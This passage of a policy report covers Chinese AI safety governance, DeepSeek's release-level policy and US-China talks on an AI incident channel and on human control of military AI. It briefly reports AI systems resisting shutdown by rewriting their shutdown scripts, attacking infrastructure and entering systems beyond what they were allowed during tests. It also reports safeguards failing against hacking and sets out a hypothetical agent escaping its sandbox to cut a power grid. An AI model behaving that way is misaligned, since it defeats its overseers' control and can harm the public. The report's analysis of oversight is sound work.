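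Moonshot then published the weights on Hugging Face in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Anyone with enough computing power can now train the model further on the kind of material that Moonshot left out, and Moonshot can't take the weights back. The company's motives are also mixed, because it has good reason to look responsible. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) described the decision as coming amid growing fear of AI-powered hacking, and the White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

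DeepSeek followed on 3 December with a policy on what it calls systemic risk. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu Xiaojie, the author of *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy; open release of its strongest models faces stricter review"), explains how it works. DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in each of the four areas and assigns it to a level:

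- L1 models are weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can release them after ordinary safety evaluations.
- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but fall short of the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled access. They need extra analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an ethics committee with at least seven members.
- L3 models match or beat those frontier models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if testing shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

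ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that approval to run a model on DeepSeek's own website does not cover an open release. DeepSeek tests models meant for open release without the filters that run on its servers, because users who download the weights won't have those filters. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and in 12% with them.

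The policy's weakness is that its levels are relative to other companies' open models. If a competitor releases a more dangerous open model, a DeepSeek model may drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. Releasing it may add little danger when a more dangerous model is already available, but if every company reasons this way, the level of danger they treat as normal rises with each release. The policy also governs only whether DeepSeek releases a model, not whether it trains one.

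DeepSeek may have written the policy as much for European regulators as for the Chinese government. Its four areas closely match those in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also uses the term "systemic risk". If DeepSeek wrote the policy because it wants to sell in Europe, the policy would be weaker evidence of what the company believes, though no less useful.

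Other Chinese companies are moving in the same direction. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in September, and ByteDance set up a safety department, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. MiniMax went further with its M4 model, which broke published cryptographic schemes and attacked the company's own infrastructure during testing. MiniMax restricted some of the model's abilities in the public release and said it would provide them only to approved research institutions in China, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The newspaper presented this as responsible conduct, which suggests that companies do not expect Beijing to punish them for limiting what they release.

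### How the testing compares

Liu Xiaojie compares DeepSeek's policy with recent decisions by two American companies. OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. DeepSeek has announced a procedure but no comparable delay. A company that is behind may have less reason to stop, since stronger models already exist elsewhere.

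The clearest comparison of safeguards comes from British and American government tests of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. K3 completed a simulated attack on a computer network, and its safeguards did not stop the testers' attempts at offensive hacking, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The public versions of leading American models have such safeguards switched on. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it is much less capable than the best American systems.

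The Chinese model was therefore less capable but easier to misuse. The difference in capability also lasts less time than it used to. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

Testing for loss of control is weaker than testing for misuse. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, found in its monitoring for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk measures had risen severalfold. Its ability to publish such results, including unflattering ones about DeepSeek, shows that some independent testing of Chinese models is possible inside China.

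### The case for optimism and its critics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, argues that China is ready to cooperate. MIRI's three-page memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026) says that Beijing has consistently signalled its willingness to engage since at least 2017. Its evidence includes Xi's speech that month and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 warning about "reckless competition" between countries. China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

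These statements matter somewhat because the speakers are senior and consistent. A Chinese negotiator would find it awkward to reject human control of AI as a topic after the president, premier and vice premier had all called for international governance. But the memo is almost entirely a list of statements and signatures. CnAISDA is the only new institution on it, and MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, four months after the launch that Carnegie describes. Much of the better evidence for MIRI's view appeared later, including the third framework and the decisions by Moonshot and DeepSeek.

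China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, argues that the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI and constrain companies and scientists, and that parts of the official idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The registration rules support this view, and CAISI gives Chinese models a "CCP alignment score" alongside their results in hacking and mathematics. But a Party determined to control what chatbots say also has good reason to fear an AI that nobody can switch off. China Media Project's objection is a better reason to word an agreement carefully than to reject one. Negotiators could name specific dangers, such as AI that helps people make pathogens or resists being shut down, instead of endorsing "AI safety" in general.

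The lack of visible enforcement is a harder problem for the optimists. There is no well-known case of a Chinese regulator blocking a frontier model because it could help build a weapon or might escape control. Liu Xiaojie doubts that companies will keep their safety promises when those conflict with commercial interests. The Trump administration's voluntary arrangements with American companies have a similar weakness, but China already has a regulator that approves AI services before launch. If Beijing extended that power to open-weight releases and used it against a company it wanted to succeed, it would be putting safety ahead of that company's success.

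Even a sincere Chinese regulator could not simply copy American methods. Much of American practice depends on the developer running the model on its own servers, where it can filter requests, ban users and fix mistakes after launch. None of this works once other people run their own copies of an open-weight model. American practice also relies partly on companies publishing embarrassing incidents, and on journalists and former employees revealing incidents that companies do not. Chinese companies and scientists work under tighter political limits, so foreign governments would probably learn less from published reports and need another way to find out what had gone wrong.

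## Talks between Washington and Beijing

If a Chinese AI laboratory had a serious accident, the American government could ask Beijing about it, and Beijing could do the same after an American accident. Until recently, the two governments had no regular talks in which to ask. Their officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024 and did not hold a second round of talks until September 2026.

### One meeting in Geneva

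In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Delegations met in Geneva six months later. The agenda covered the risks of AI, global governance and other issues of mutual concern, according to *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026).

The talks produced no joint statement or joint project. According to Geopolitechs, the Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". In diplomacy, "candid" usually means that people disagreed openly, and the two sides did. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about export controls. China also wanted the United Nations at the centre of rule-making, while the United States avoided endorsing that and preferred to speak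 of "global consensus" rather than rules or standards.

Sun, a researcher at Tsinghua University, writes that Geneva made AI a standing item in talks between the two governments. That overstates the result, because the AI talks did not continue. Biden and Xi made their November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons separately, at their own summit. Many people expected the AI talks to resume after Trump returned to office, but according to Geopolitechs his administration was lukewarm and the two governments argued mainly about chips.

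### Beijing, May 2026

By the spring of 2026, AI had become a more urgent security problem. Anthropic had withheld a powerful model, Mythos, from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. In an AFP report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, analysts said Trump and Xi shared worries about cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and AI-designed bioweapons.

The main records of their May summit nevertheless do not mention AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, rare earths, beef and poultry. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) lists eight fields in which the two countries would increase exchanges, including tourism and agriculture.

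Bessent gave the first public hint in his CNBC interview, when he mentioned a planned "protocol" for keeping models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, four days after Wang's briefing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. His description was much broader than Bessent's. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of promoting the development of AI, improving its governance and serving the common welfare of the international community.

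The two governments could therefore have left with different ideas of what they had agreed to discuss. Bessent's purpose is narrow enough for security specialists to work on, while Guo's could cover almost anything, including China's access to foreign technology. Trump gave Fox News a third account, much of it about how far ahead the United States was and how surprised Xi had been to learn this.

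### Washington, September 2026

Officials took up the subject four months later. On the weekend before Xi's state visit, the two countries' trade teams met in the United States for their eighth round of consultations. Securities Times' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) ("Commerce ministry: China and US hold first dialogue on AI") quoted a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman as saying that the teams held a "first dialogue" on AI during the talks. He presumably meant the first within the trade talks, since the Geneva meeting came earlier. Berkowitz reported that Bessent used the occasion to press for the incident channel.

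After the summit, both governments published accounts of what they had agreed. The American account is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes it. The Chinese account appeared in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

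| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | An "exchange" that "will occur by November 2026" | A "round" in November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

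The two versions are so similar that negotiators had probably agreed on a common text, which they do not seem to have done in May. The biggest visible difference is the name, because Xinhua kept the ordinary term for AI. The difference between an "exchange" and a "round" seemed trivial at the time but mattered more in November.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

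### Shenzhen and the November session

Bessent had already said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks, including agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) ("China and US to restart AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen"). Chinese officials wanted that session to deal with specifics. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US-China AI dialogue in November discuss?"), an article from a social media account of the state broadcaster CCTV, that time had been very short in September. The article set out three topics for November:

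- Common standards for classifying AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control.
- The scope, deadlines and procedure for reporting incidents.
- A broader framework for AI governance, in which China takes a full part and more countries are heard.

The Chinese foreign ministry said less. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026) ("When will the US-China AI dialogue hold its first meeting?").

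Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit of Pacific economies. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports both statements but does not list any new agreement on AI. Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's remarks as Xinhua reported them are compatible with Bessent's account but are about AI in general.

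Neither account mentions a session of the AI dialogue or anyone who attended one. On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still listed the next session for November, so it is uncertain whether the session took place. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the promised "exchange" might just be the leaders' meeting. If the White House sees it that way, Washington has kept its promise, but a conversation between two presidents is hardly a "round" of talks as Beijing uses the word. Neither account of Shenzhen includes a definition of a major risk or a deadline for reporting an incident. Trump and Xi have another opportunity in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce to settle.

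### Who runs the talks

Bessent leads the US side. His counterpart in the September talks was Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to a reporter's question quoted in Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) ("Have China and the US agreed on an emergency hotline for AI safety?"). He Lifeng is also China's chief trade negotiator, which may be why Mao referred the Bloomberg reporter to another department.

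The Treasury most likely got this role because Bessent and He already had a working channel, with teams that met regularly, and could easily add AI to their agenda. This is an inference from the order of events. The Treasury's part in the secret American benchmark is a weaker explanation, because the NSA and CISA share that work and neither runs the talks.

The arrangement gives the talks more political weight than they had in Geneva. A vice premier can instruct several ministries, unlike the foreign ministry department that led the Chinese side in 2024. Bessent and He also report to leaders who met three times in seven months. This probably helped the two governments agree on an incident channel at the first summit after their teams discussed it.

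Senior officials have little time, and in these talks they must divide it among AI, soybeans, coal and tariffs. Few trade officials could settle what counts as a serious loss of control of an AI system, so specialists would have to do that between the high-level meetings. AI talks that depend on the trade channel could also stop if the trade truce collapsed, even if both sides still wanted to discuss AI.

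Chinese officials may also hesitate to tell Bessent about an accident, because he has floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies and might use the information against the company responsible. They could more easily confide in specialists who had no part in sanctions, but those specialists would have less power to act on what they heard.

### Guardrails and human control

In May, Trump said he wanted guardrails. In September, just after agreeing to the incident channel, he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Kratsios, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*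 (2026). The administration also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Washington can want guardrails with China and still oppose global rules. It can walk away from an understanding with one government, but a global body might make rules that other countries expect it to follow. Trump's worry about America's lead in AI is a bigger obstacle to an agreement. If he rejects any guardrail that might slow American companies, only the two lightest levels of cooperation remain.

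Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control sounds more ambitious, but he has not publicly specified a test, a threshold or an inspector for it. Xiao wrote in September that Beijing had not yet set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, which left the United States to shape much of it. Events later that month supported her view, because the incident channel was an American proposal.

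On 28 September, a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China was changing its position. The reporter said the new mechanism seemed to follow the limited American approach, although China had long argued for a broader, multilateral one. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) ("China's foreign ministry on the US-China AI dialogue mechanism"), Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and added that China would also keep talking to the United States. He did not say whether China's position was changing.

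The three topics in the Yuyuan Tantian article are the closest thing to a Chinese agenda. Because they came from anonymous sources through a social media account, Beijing can drop any of them without embarrassment. Washington could accept the first two fairly easily, but the third, which calls for more countries to be heard, could lead towards the global governance that Kratsios has ruled out.

Another proposal would make "human control" more specific. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") suggests that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The talks would then focus on companies' obligations to the public before an accident, rather than on what governments tell each other afterward. This would also mean asking Trump for the kind of guardrail he was reluctant to add.

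### How unofficial dialogue works

Scholars and scientists from the two countries have met far more often than officials have. In these unofficial (Track II) dialogues, they speak for themselves, so they can try out ideas that diplomats could not safely raise. For example, a Chinese scholar might ask how Washington would react to a list of hospitals and power stations that neither side may attack with AI. An American can answer frankly without committing the US government. If the idea fails, both governments can truthfully say they never proposed it.

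If the idea survives, the participants try to write it down in words that work in both languages, then explain it to officials at home. A negotiator who picks it up later at least knows that some informed people on the other side did not reject it. The weakness of this method is that the participants may have little influence. A Chinese scholar may feel unable to depart from the official line, and the current US administration may ignore an American who advised the last one.

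The best-established series of talks on AI and security began in October 2019. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, runs it with Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"). The two governments held one official meeting on AI in the same period. The two institutions have published interim findings from the project, and each has issued three reports on AI terminology.

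The work on terminology may be the most useful of these results, because a glossary can reveal an ambiguity like that of 通用人工智能 years before anyone drafts a treaty. But a glossary and a list of meetings do not show that officials have read the definitions or that governments used what the participants discussed.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, aim to produce public statements. They bring together leading computer scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines. Under these, AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, or seek undue power. They should not carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or mislead their makers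 about whether they could do any of these things. In Venice that September, the group called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, and for independent research into verification.

These statements show that prominent scientists in both countries can agree on a text about severe risks. They are less useful as treaty drafts. For example, the first red line allows self-improvement with human approval, so it might permit the self-training that Z.ai has announced. Nobody has defined "undue" power. Some of the same concerns later appeared in official Chinese documents, including the 2026 safety framework, but the drafters could have taken them from many other sources.

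### Xiao Qian's proposals

Xiao works at an institution that hosts such meetings, and her September article is an example of what unofficial participants can offer official ones. She uses three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the evidence: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider effects on society.

On misuse, Xiao suggests that the two governments identify types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks. They could also work together against deepfakes and fraud, and make their watermarks for AI-generated content compatible so that each country's tools can recognise fakes made with the other's models. On malfunctions, besides the joint working group on testing, she wants the two sides to work towards common ways of classifying risks and releasing models responsibly, and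 to tell each other about vulnerabilities they find in AI systems.

The third category covers child protection, jobs and education. Xiao thinks it may be the easiest place to show goodwill because it is the least politically sensitive. She may be right, but it also has the least bearing on an AI that escapes control or helps someone make a pathogen. The two governments could spend several sessions on children's online safety and never reach the harder subjects. Because the meetings happen only a few times a year, her other two categories are a better use of them.

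Parts of Xiao's list soon appeared in official plans. Within three weeks of her article, the two governments had agreed to create a channel for incidents. The Yuyuan Tantian article then named risk classification as a topic for November, and Bessent said he expected an exchange of methods for testing models before release. Unofficial dialogue may not explain this, since these ideas were already common among specialists in both countries and Washington had its own incident proposal. The overlap shows perhaps only that Xiao knew what officials might accept.

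Xiao also warns that the supply of such ideas is at risk because Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. She wants safe venues, online or in third countries, where researchers can meet without worrying that taking part will make their future travel harder or cause political trouble for their employers. Xiao gives no figures for the decline, and she has a reason to stress it because her centre depends on these contacts. But researchers who fear losing a visa may well stay away, and those who do seldom say that this is why.

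According to Xiao, the main obstacles to cooperation are political rather than technical. In the months before her article, the United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots, and a Chinese government database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington did not follow this advice in November, when it tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. The summit went ahead anyway, so leaders' meetings may be more robust than Xiao feared, though this may not be true of technical talks, where people have to share information.

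### Do the talks replace limits?

Sceptics can point out that talks are easy to hold and can look like action. A president who wants no limits on AI can use them to show worried voters and legislators that he is doing something. The first Soviet-American negotiations on limiting strategic weapons produced two signed agreements in thirty months, from November 1969 to May 1972. Thirty months after Biden and Xi agreed to talk about AI, the two governments had met once and were agreeing to start again, while AI companies kept developing the technology.

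The related charge, that one side is using the talks to gain time, is harder to support. A government gains time only if its rival postpones something. The November chip controls suggest that Beijing has not secured a delay in the measure it cares about most, and neither country has paused its AI development because of the talks. If both would have continued at the same speed without a dialogue, the dialogue is not delaying an agreement.

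Supporters of the talks reply that the two countries need to prepare before they can agree on limits. According to CBS News, analysts thought the September summit was important because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. A treaty would also need officials who know whom to call and already agree on what terms such as "major risk" mean. The Yuyuan Tantian article similarly argues that without incident reports, nobody can build up a collection of past cases and learn from it how the risks are changing. Soviet and American negotiators had an easier start because both sides knew what a missile was and could count launchers from space.

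This is a good reason to hold talks, but only if officials do the preparatory work. A fair test would be whether the two governments can define a major risk and set a deadline for reporting one, since neither step requires inspectors in a data centre or makes any company slow down. If they have not done both after several more rounds, they will find it hard to blame the failure on chips or military secrets, and the suspicion that the talks are mainly for show will be much more convincing.

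## Incident alerts and human control of military AI

Each government's account of the September summit covers the promised incident channel in one sentence. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals communicate and avoid escalating a conflict by accident.

The governments have been slow to fill in the details. A week after the summit, the headline *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington would propose. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents the two sides should report or what either should do after an alert.

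### One incident, step by step

Suppose an American company is training an AI agent to find software flaws. The agent escapes its test environment and reaches the control systems of a power grid in Fujian, the Chinese province that faces Taiwan. Substations shut down and two million people lose power. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to servers in the United States, and China's leaders have about six hours to decide whether it was an accident or the start of a military operation.

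A milder version of this has already happened. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, so nobody had reason to suspect that the US government had ordered the intrusion.

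A company has to notice that its agent has escaped, and it may not know where the agent has gone until someone complains. If the agent runs on an open-weight model that a stranger has downloaded, the developer may never find out. The September agreement does not mention companies, so detection depends on whatever monitoring each company already has.

The company then has to report the incident to Washington. It has reasons to wait, because its engineers don't yet know what went wrong and its lawyers will worry about liability. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about major training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly promised the other that it will make companies report incidents.

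American officials must now decide whether to warn Beijing. The original American proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), but the agreement still has no public threshold for a warning. If the threshold is actual harm, Washington would wait until it knew about the blackout. If the threshold is loss of control, it would warn Beijing as soon as the agent escaped, which might be hours earlier. Warning earlier is more useful, but it would also produce more false alarms and reveal more about American laboratories.

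The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI and use that definition to decide when to slow AI development. Tying a slowdown to the definition could backfire by giving both governments a reason to set the threshold high and report less.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, one government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. For the engineers in Fujian, the most useful message would also describe how to recognise the agent and shut it down. The September agreement does not specify what a message should contain. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told EconoTimes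 that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information. However, instructions for stopping a hacking agent may well be sensitive.

For an alert to work, someone in Beijing has to be on duty to receive it, understand it and have access to the leaders who are deciding how to respond. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises the mismatch between the two delegations at Geneva, where American technical experts faced Chinese foreign policy officials. Such a mismatch wastes time in a meeting, but in the Fujian case it could use up most of the six hours. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an endorsement by leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action.

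Neither government has published any commitment to acknowledge an incident warning, to hold off retaliation while the other investigates, or to explain the cause later. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body to fill this gap. It would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. Its subgroups would include technical officials and company representatives.

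Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. That description omits a case raised by Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, in which China learns that a laboratory in a third country has lost control of a very advanced system. It also omits requests for information. In the Fujian case, if no warning comes, the obvious step is for Beijing to ask Washington what is happening.

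### How much a notice is worth

Suppose Chinese officials at first think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They believe Washington would manage to send a notice within six hours of a real accident 60% of the time, and that an attacker would send a false notice 20% of the time. These figures are invented to illustrate the uses and limits of a notice.

The probability of an attack falls from 50% to 25% if a notice arrives and rises to 67% if none does. A channel for notices therefore makes silence more suspicious, and a company that takes a day to tell Washington about an accident could make the United States look responsible for an attack.

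The result depends heavily on how often Beijing thinks an attacker would lie. If it believes an attacker would send a false notice 60% of the time, as often as an honest government would send a true one, the notice leaves the probability unchanged at 50%.

There are good reasons to expect governments to lie in incident alerts. An attacker could call its attack an accident to delay retaliation while the attack continued, and the victim's reply might reveal how much damage the attack had done. The claim could also let the victim back down without losing face, and the victim might accept it even without believing it. A government could also send a false alert in good faith if it passed on a company's mistaken report.

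A notice is harder to fake if it helps the victim. Suppose Washington sends working instructions for shutting the agent down. An attacker would rarely do this, because it would end the attack. If an attacker would send them 2% of the time, and an honest government could do so in time only 30% of the time, receiving them would reduce the probability that the incident was an attack to about 6%. An agreement that required the sender to help stop the system would therefore do more to prevent a war than one that required only a prompt phone call.

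A state also has reasons to withhold a true notice, since the notice may invite sanctions and reveal to the rival what the escaped system can do.

### What earlier agreements had

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow diplomatic messages were. Ruhl quotes the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled handing urgent telegrams to a messenger and praying he wouldn't stop on the way to chat with a girl. The hotline was originally a teletype link because written messages gave translators an exact text to work from.

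The hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. The Soviets could see the aircraft but not tell why they were there. An AI incident would pose the same problem, and the victim might also not know whose system it was seeing.

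Later agreements defined what the parties had to report.

| Arrangement | What calls for a message | Who handles it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline (1963) | An emergency, as either government judges it | Staffed terminals in both capitals | Nothing specified |
| US-Soviet accidents agreement (1971) | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon; some missile launches | The hotline, in urgent cases | The weapon's owner tries to make it harmless |
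| Incidents at Sea agreement (1972) | Collisions and other incidents between the two navies | Naval attachés | Yearly review by the navies |
| US-China defence telephone link (2008) | Nothing specified | The two militaries | Nothing specified |
| US-China AI incident channel (2026) | An "AI incident", which neither side has publicly defined | Not announced | Not announced |

The 1971 agreement is the closest model for AI because it covers accidents and requires the country that owns the weapon to act. Ruhl proposes an AI version that would also require notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, as the 1971 agreement did for missile launches. But notice of a training run would reveal a country's progress to its rivals, so governments would probably resist that requirement more than the others.

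The 1972 agreement instead set rules for Soviet and American warships, which had been harassing one another at sea and sometimes colliding. One rule barred them from aiming guns at the other side's ships in mock attacks, and the two navies met every year to review violations. Naval officers could do this without involving their leaders and without limiting either fleet.

The US National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body set up by Congress, suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, has also pointed to the 1972 agreement as a model. The agreement's yearly reviews would suit AI well because they would build up a record of incidents and of who had told the truth about them. Its rules would be harder to apply, because an AI agent, unlike a warship with a flag and a captain who can answer for it, may be running on rented servers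 under a false name.

### Calls that went unanswered

The United States and China already have crisis lines, but their record is poor. They established a link between the two capitals in 1998 and a military one in 2008. Ruhl cites one apparent success, in 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley reportedly used the military line to reassure his counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack.

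The best-known failure came in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. China's defence ministry later said Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, fears that a hotline for AI could go unused in the same way.

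That explanation suggests that Beijing and Washington see a crisis line somewhat differently. American officials want a line that is most reliable when relations are worst, whereas China has tended to treat contact as something it can withdraw in protest. In 2022 it suspended several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

Those dialogues included the maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren use as a model for their proposed body. The talks began in 1998 and resumed in 2024. This history supports the argument that regular, narrow meetings can survive for decades, but it gives less assurance that anyone will answer during a particular crisis.

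The balloon incident also shows that the government with the most to explain is likely to go silent, as China did after its balloon was found. The AI channel likewise relies on a warning from the government whose system caused the trouble, which will usually be the more embarrassed of the two. However, the public record may make crisis lines look less useful than they are. As Ruhl points out, most crisis communications are classified, and nobody can know how past crises would have gone without the lines.

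### The nuclear pledge

A warning helps only if people are still making the decisions. According to The Jerusalem Post, Jiang describes how one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and how the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened. Such an exchange could be over before anyone had time to call the other side, which is one reason both governments have also discussed human control.

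In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Lonergan. Participants in the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had earlier found that they agreed on this aim, according to Brookings (2025). This is one of the better examples of an idea moving from scholars to leaders, though both governments may well have held the idea already.

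The pledge is easier to believe than most unverified promises because it serves the interests of those who made it. A president does not want a machine to start a nuclear war without permission, and a Party that insists on controlling the army wants it even less. The subject also looks promising to people who have negotiated with China, though the evidence comes from a very small sample. Kimmel asked seven former American officials, all from one diplomat's contacts, to rate twelve possible topics for AI talks, and only nuclear risk and the use of AI to fix flaws in open-source software scored above 50% for feasibility.

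But the pledge covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could still interpret radar data, estimate an enemy's intentions and recommend a target before a person decides, and the pledge would still be met if a president acted on its bad advice. The Jerusalem Post cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who called the statement an important point of agreement but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI can worsen human blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

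Two participants in the unofficial dialogue want further limits. Jiang would ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Neither rule would have prevented the accident in Fujian, where no one ordered an attack. But a country that believed its rival followed these rules would have less reason to assume that such an incident was deliberate.

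### What "involved" means

The November 2026 understanding extends human control to other military decisions, but the public knows its content mainly from Bessent, who described it in different ways in one interview. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved".

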